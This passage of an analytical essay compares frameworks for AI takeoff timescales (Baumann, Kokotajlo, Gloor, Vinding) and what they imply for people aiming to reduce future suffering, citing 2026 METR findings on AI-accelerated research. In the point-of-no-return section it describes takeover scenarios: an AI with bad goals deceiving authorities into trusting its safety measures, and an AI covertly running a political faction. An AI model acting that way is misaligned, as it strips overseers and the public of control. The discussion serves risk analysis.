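| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | Calendar years | Capability |
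| AI Futures Project | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | Calendar years | Capability, mainly in AI research |
| Planned Obsolescence | Automated science | Technology from science fiction | Years of progress at the old pace | Physical technology |
| Alexander, diffusion gap | AI could do 90% of knowledge work | AI does half of it | Calendar years | Deployment |

### The point of no return

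Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objected to economic measures in general. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that what matters is the point of no return, when we lose most of our ability to reduce the risks from AI. This loss would probably be gradual, and it could happen long before anything dramatic, for example when a company finishes training a flawed system or deploys it.

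Kokotajlo argues that advances in AI cause economic growth after some delay, and may also cause a point of no return after some delay. The two effects may need different abilities and the delays may differ, so anyone who expects the effects to coincide should explain why. The point of no return could come first in several ways. Speeding up the whole economy takes new products, factories and cheap AI, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day could run a political faction from behind the scenes. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves. An AI with bad goals might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid.

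In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government pools the country's computing centers and creates an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy around the clock at human speed would cost about $88 million a year, less than a millionth of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Such a system could outmaneuver its opponents while AI's share of output barely moved. Kokotajlo wrote about economic growth and did not discuss Baumann's measure, but his objection applies to both.

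Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. In 1700, world output was still roughly following its trend since antiquity, and growth only really picked up around 1850. Yet by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear whose culture would dominate the world. He rightly warns against relying on the analogy. Much of the colonized world later regained its independence, so the outcome may have been less settled than it looked in 1700. Still, the case shows that large shifts in power can come before growth speeds up.

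Kokotajlo thought the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, as it accelerates, or years later. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, it comes around when growth accelerates, in the late 2030s or early 2040s, because he thinks it probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or something far more intelligent. He allows that superhumanly persuasive AI could bring it sooner.

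The strongest recent support for Kokotajlo comes from Paul Christiano, whose growth test Kokotajlo criticized. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. World output has been growing by only a few percent a year, so it could not complete a four-year doubling by then. Such a system might not use its power, and Christiano's estimate leaves a two-thirds chance that it won't exist within the year. Still, he evidently no longer expects a long economic warning in every case.

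Kokotajlo also proposed defining slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures serve as warnings, whether AI systems are diverse, whether people are alarmed, whether many projects share the lead, and whether the world has already become strange. He admitted that this is imprecise but preferred it to a precise definition of the wrong thing. Its drawback is that two people could agree on every date and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow.

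Baumann's separate endpoint, the steady state, answers part of the objection. It does not depend on output, so an AI with a tiny share of the economy could bring it about by a takeover, years before that share reached 50%. Baumann discussed only cases where the steady state comes after the 50% mark, but his definitions allow either order. Political time also fits the colonial example, in which politics changed a great deal while the economy grew very little.

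The steady state is when power stops changing, and people may lose their influence over the outcome well before that. Suppose several AI systems push humanity aside and then compete with one another for a century. We would pass the point of no return a hundred years before the steady state. Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other, so rivalry among AIs need not protect us. The date of a lasting steady state is therefore only the latest possible date for the point of no return, and it could be far too late to plan around.

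Later writers often keep these dates apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the time until AI has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover, and sees good reasons to care about all of them. Baumann similarly asks two questions instead of one, but leaves out the point of no return. Political time would not reveal that point either, because it counts changes in who holds power, and hardly any power changes hands on the day a company deploys an AI whose dangerous flaw nobody has noticed.

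## What follows for people who want to reduce future suffering?

Baumann gives his advice in posts other than the timescales essay. In them, he asks whether altruists should try to shape AI at all and, if so, whether technical research is the best way to do it.

### When is technical work worth doing?

In June 2017, nine months before the essay, Baumann argued in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* that timelines and takeoff speed affect the value of technical safety research through three variables.

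How AI develops affects whether the control problem, which is how to make superintelligent AI act in accordance with human values, is of central importance. A hard takeoff makes uncontrolled AI more likely. It could also remove humans from decision-making so quickly that non-technical efforts fail, and spreading good values achieves little if AI ignores human values. But if AI develops like an economy, with no single agent in charge, there is nothing to control in the usual sense, and shaping it might be as hard as shaping industrialization was.

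The value of safety work also depends on how much of it other people will do. With a long timeline or a soft takeoff, AI failures would cause damage while there was still time to respond, so customers and regulators would demand safer systems. Baumann thought safety might eventually attract as much money and talent as climate change, in which case a few altruists would add little, except on questions that would otherwise remain neglected. He expected few others to work on preventing s-risks, one of his own priorities. If powerful AI arrives unexpectedly soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each of them will matter more.

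The last variable is how well we can foresee what form AI will take. Researchers can't find useful technical measures without a fairly good idea of the system they are trying to make safe. Uncertainty about AI's form also hampers work on policy or values, but to a lesser extent.

Baumann leaned toward expecting a soft takeoff, relatively long timelines and AI spread across the economy. This made him mildly sceptical that technical work on the control problem was the best approach. He still considered it viable, partly because he might be wrong about this scenario.

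### Leverage and the steady state

The link to the framework is clearest in Baumann's *Summary of my views on AI risk* (July 2019), which describes a common argument for prioritising AI. According to this argument, sudden progress may soon give a single AI system a decisive strategic advantage. Values would then stop evolving, and the system would shape the universe according to its own. Anyone who influences how people build the system therefore has exceptional leverage over the far future.

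Baumann doubted that a steady state would follow so quickly. He thought it more likely that no actor could seize all power, and that many actors with different goals would remain for some time. In that case, shaping AI might not be a good way to affect the far future, even if AI changed society a great deal. He compared AI to electricity, which had a large impact even though shaping its development was arguably not a top priority for past altruists.

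Suppose an altruist's influence halves with every 50 years' worth of ordinary political change. Then 87% of it survives if the steady state comes after 10 years' worth of change, but only 0.1% if it comes after 500 years' worth. The half-life is invented, and some choices become entrenched instead of fading. But if influence does fade, the delay should be measured in political change rather than calendar years, because the passage of time alone doesn't reduce influence. A contest that lasted 20 calendar years could erase almost all of an altruist's influence if it involved centuries' worth of political change.

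In 2017, Baumann made an argument that seems to point the other way. He suggested that the first transition to advanced AI might be an "event horizon". If economy-like AI comes first and a unified, agent-like superintelligence emerges later, the AI systems that exist by then would be far more intelligent than we are and would drive development, so our technical work could hardly affect the later AI. On this view, we should concentrate on the first transition because it is the last we can influence directly.

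The two arguments are logically compatible, since one is about what we can reach and the other about what lasts:

lasting effect = change to the first advanced AI × share of that change that survives until the steady state

We have no direct way to change the AI that comes after the event horizon. The electricity comparison suggests that the second factor may be close to zero. Together, these points imply that there is only one opportunity for direct technical work and that it may be a poor one, which is a gloomier conclusion than that of either post on its own.

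They describe the world after the transition less well. An event horizon requires AI so superior that human efforts no longer matter. By 2019, Baumann's default scenario was that the abilities of civilization as a whole would increase gradually, and he thought it plausible that AI would augment human intelligence or merge with it. People in that world could keep correcting course, so there would be no sharp horizon and less reason to treat the first transition as special.

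### Why alignment might not be enough

Baumann expected AI systems to be mostly aligned with their operators' values, at least in a narrow sense. Everybody wants AI that does what they want, so there is strong pressure to solve alignment. He also thought alignment might not be enough to reduce future suffering, and might not even be "robustly positive".

The scenarios in Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, help to explain why. An AI that colonizes space might use sentient workers, or run simulations of evolution that recreate millions of years of animal suffering. An AI that obeyed its operators perfectly could do the same if they didn't care about such minds. But an AI that killed everyone and filled space with unconscious machinery would at least cause no further suffering. Getting an AI's values only half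 right could be worse, because an AI meant to fill the universe with happy minds might create the minds without checking that they are happy.

People who want to reduce suffering can't assume that progress on alignment will do so. Baumann was therefore mostly interested in "worst-case" safety, meaning measures aimed specifically at preventing s-risks from AI. These concerns don't make alignment harmful on balance, since an uncontrolled AI could also create suffering minds.

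In a question-and-answer thread about his work, Baumann said one reason to focus on the worst futures is that the gap in expected suffering between them and the median future may be much larger than the gap between the median and the best. Suffering can't fall below zero, which limits how much can be prevented in futures that contain little of it. For example, if a future with a 1% chance contains 100,000 units of suffering and all other futures contain 10, eliminating the bad future's suffering prevents 1,000 units in expectation, while eliminating it in all the others prevents 9.9. The result depends on how bad and how likely the worst case is. Baumann had also looked into whether to focus on merely bad futures, which are more likely, and regarded the question as open.

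Baumann's doubts about a single dominant AI also affect which dangers deserve attention, because how actors treat each other matters more if many of them remain. He warned that escalating conflicts between "human-AI systems" could do great harm, and in 2018 he finished a paper on how to get learning agents to cooperate. In the thread, he described success as a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable mechanisms for compromise. His example of a compromise was cultivated meat, which can reduce animal suffering while people continue to eat meat.

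Much of this work is not technical. Baumann's 2017 list of options included AI policy, international cooperation and the spread of altruistic values, and he thought effective altruists somewhat neglected non-technical work on AI. Such work also depends less than technical work on how powerful minds come about. By 2019 Baumann saw AI as one example of how people might become able to edit the minds that drive innovation, which would accelerate growth. Brain emulations or biologically enhanced humans might have the same effect. He thought the key question in each case was how to design those minds so that the outcome does not involve vast suffering.

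### Gloor and Vinding on whether to prioritize AI

Gloor also cares about preventing suffering but concluded that AI deserves priority, calling it "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. Most good works "dilute" over time as societies change or collapse. But a superintelligence would try to preserve its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. It might remain in control for millions of years. It could also colonize space, so the stakes would be higher than in any other scenario.

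Gloor's argument about dilution is much the same as Baumann's about electricity, but the two men differ on whether AI will soon end the dilution. Gloor's proposals were mostly about values, such as raising concern for the suffering of "weird" minds, and he did not claim that everyone should do technical research.

Magnus Vinding, Baumann's colleague at the Center for Reducing Suffering, replied point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. His main objection is that a single system would have to outcompete a whole civilization whose members also have specialized software and machines, which he saw barely any reason to expect. He also argued that greater cognitive ability would not quickly remove limits on energy and hardware. He noted that most of our machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers can double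 that only once or twice.

Vinding also treated Gloor's scenario as a chain of eight steps, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied their probabilities. The result is 77% with probabilities of 93 to 99% per step, which Vinding attributed to Gloor for illustration, and about 0.000004% with Vinding's own rough numbers. A probability of 75% for every step gives 10% overall, and 50% gives 0.4%.

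This calculation supports Vinding's case less than it seems to, because it assumes that every step is necessary and because even a 10% chance of the most consequential event in history would deserve a lot of attention. His case therefore depends more on his claim that the stakes are equally high in other scenarios. Humans with advanced tools could also colonize space, perhaps while great powers race each other, and could create just as many suffering minds. Vinding thought this much more likely than colonization by a rogue AI. If he is right, promoting concern for suffering is worthwhile in both scenarios, while keeping AI under human control helps only against a rogue AI. He also pointed out that many prominent AI safety researchers value human survival and control, so people with other values should give those researchers' priorities less weight.

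Vinding extended the argument to takeoff speed in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022). AI could take many decades or even centuries to become dominant, and values could still become locked in at the end. He saw no clear reason why the stakes should be lower than in a fast takeoff, and thought that slow change might make altruists more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. Focusing on slow scenarios might therefore be more promising, although he didn't claim that it was.

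Vinding suggested working on institutions and values, which affect many agents at once, and building up money and a movement for later use. Trying to influence a single dominant system is risky, because we might pick the wrong one. But Baumann wrote in a 2017 post that in a slow scenario, many more people will have time to notice the problem and work on it. Altruists who act now may therefore make more difference in fast scenarios, even if those are less likely.

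### Baumann's forecast, eight years later

In October 2018, Baumann put the probability of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%. He had seen no ground-breaking result since the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he would have expected such results "all the time" if AGI were near. Technologies that attract serious investment usually improve smoothly, as cars and computers did, and AI seemed especially likely to do the same if intelligence is a collection of many skills. More money might not help much if talented researchers were the main bottleneck. Financial markets also seemed to dismiss the idea that AGI was near. He rejected the argument that ignorance justifies a figure like 10%, because giving 10% to every dramatic possibility would make it nearly certain that one of them happens.

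The ten years end in October 2028. Baumann used the usual definition of AGI, based on ability. He noted that he preferred his own, based on half of the economy. He didn't think the choice mattered much for his argument, but it now does.

Baumann will almost certainly be right on the economic definition. AI output was about 0.8% of US output in 2025. To reach 50% by October 2028, it would have to grow more than fourfold a year relative to the rest of the economy, but it has recently grown a little over twofold a year.

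His forecast looks much too confident on the definition based on ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so if the trend continued they would reach about 2,300 hours by October 2028, somewhat more than a working year. The tasks are largely in software, so even this would not show that AI could do *any* intellectual task.

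Baumann thought it implausible that AI would greatly speed up its own development before it was highly intelligent. METR spent three months inside Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up AI development for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

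Baumann's own view of AI abilities should have made this less surprising. If AI becomes superhuman in one domain after another, AI research could be one of the early ones. Gloor had raised this possibility in 2016, writing that self-improvement might require only a system specialized in AI science, rather than general intelligence.

Forecasters still disagree about AI timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a debate Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any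 human expert before 2029, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than 50%.

Erdil's deadline falls only two months after Baumann's, and the event in Erdil's forecast is at least as demanding as AGI. So even Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, gives a probability at least ten times Baumann's. But Erdil has eight more years of evidence, and a low forecast isn't wrong just because later evidence points the other way. If AGI hasn't arrived by October 2028, that will hardly distinguish Baumann from the people he was arguing against, who also expected it not to arrive by then and gave it a chance of perhaps 10%.

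Baumann's 2019 summary is harder to defend. In it, he called the probability of advanced AI very small within "10 or 20 years", which means up to 2039. Erdil is sceptical of fast progress, yet his median date for full automation, which goes well beyond Baumann's 50% mark, is 2040.

Baumann doesn't seem to have revised these forecasts in public. The latest AI post on his site, from May 2020, summarizes another researcher's work. His book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is about s-risks in general, and one of its eleven chapters is on emerging technologies, according to the table of contents published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. In *Review of the book* (2023), Rozas reports no AI timeline but describes priorities much like the earlier ones. Baumann favors AI safety, better political institutions and above all moral advocacy, and warns that instability could lead to arms races or give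 malevolent people access to dangerous technology.

### How the new evidence affects the strategy

Shorter timelines weaken only one of Baumann's reasons for doubting that altruists should focus on shaping AI. The leverage argument also depends on a steady state following soon after AI arrives. Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra research labor from helping much, but such a shortage could still slow progress later.

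Some evidence also goes against Baumann's expectation that AI would be widely distributed. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a large share for two companies but far from a monopoly, and a long contest among several powerful actors remains quite possible.

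Judged by Baumann's variables from 2017, the case for technical work is stronger now than it was then. If powerful AI is only a few years away, it will probably resemble today's models, which researchers can study directly, and other people will have less time to solve the problem first. People who prioritize reducing suffering therefore have more reason to do technical research on worst cases, which few others are likely to do.

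Shorter timelines make slower methods less useful. Moral advocacy can take decades to change a society, and money saved for the 2040s can't influence AI built in 2028. These methods would still be useful if a long struggle over power and values followed the arrival of powerful AI, as long as humans, or AIs that cared what humans valued, still took part.
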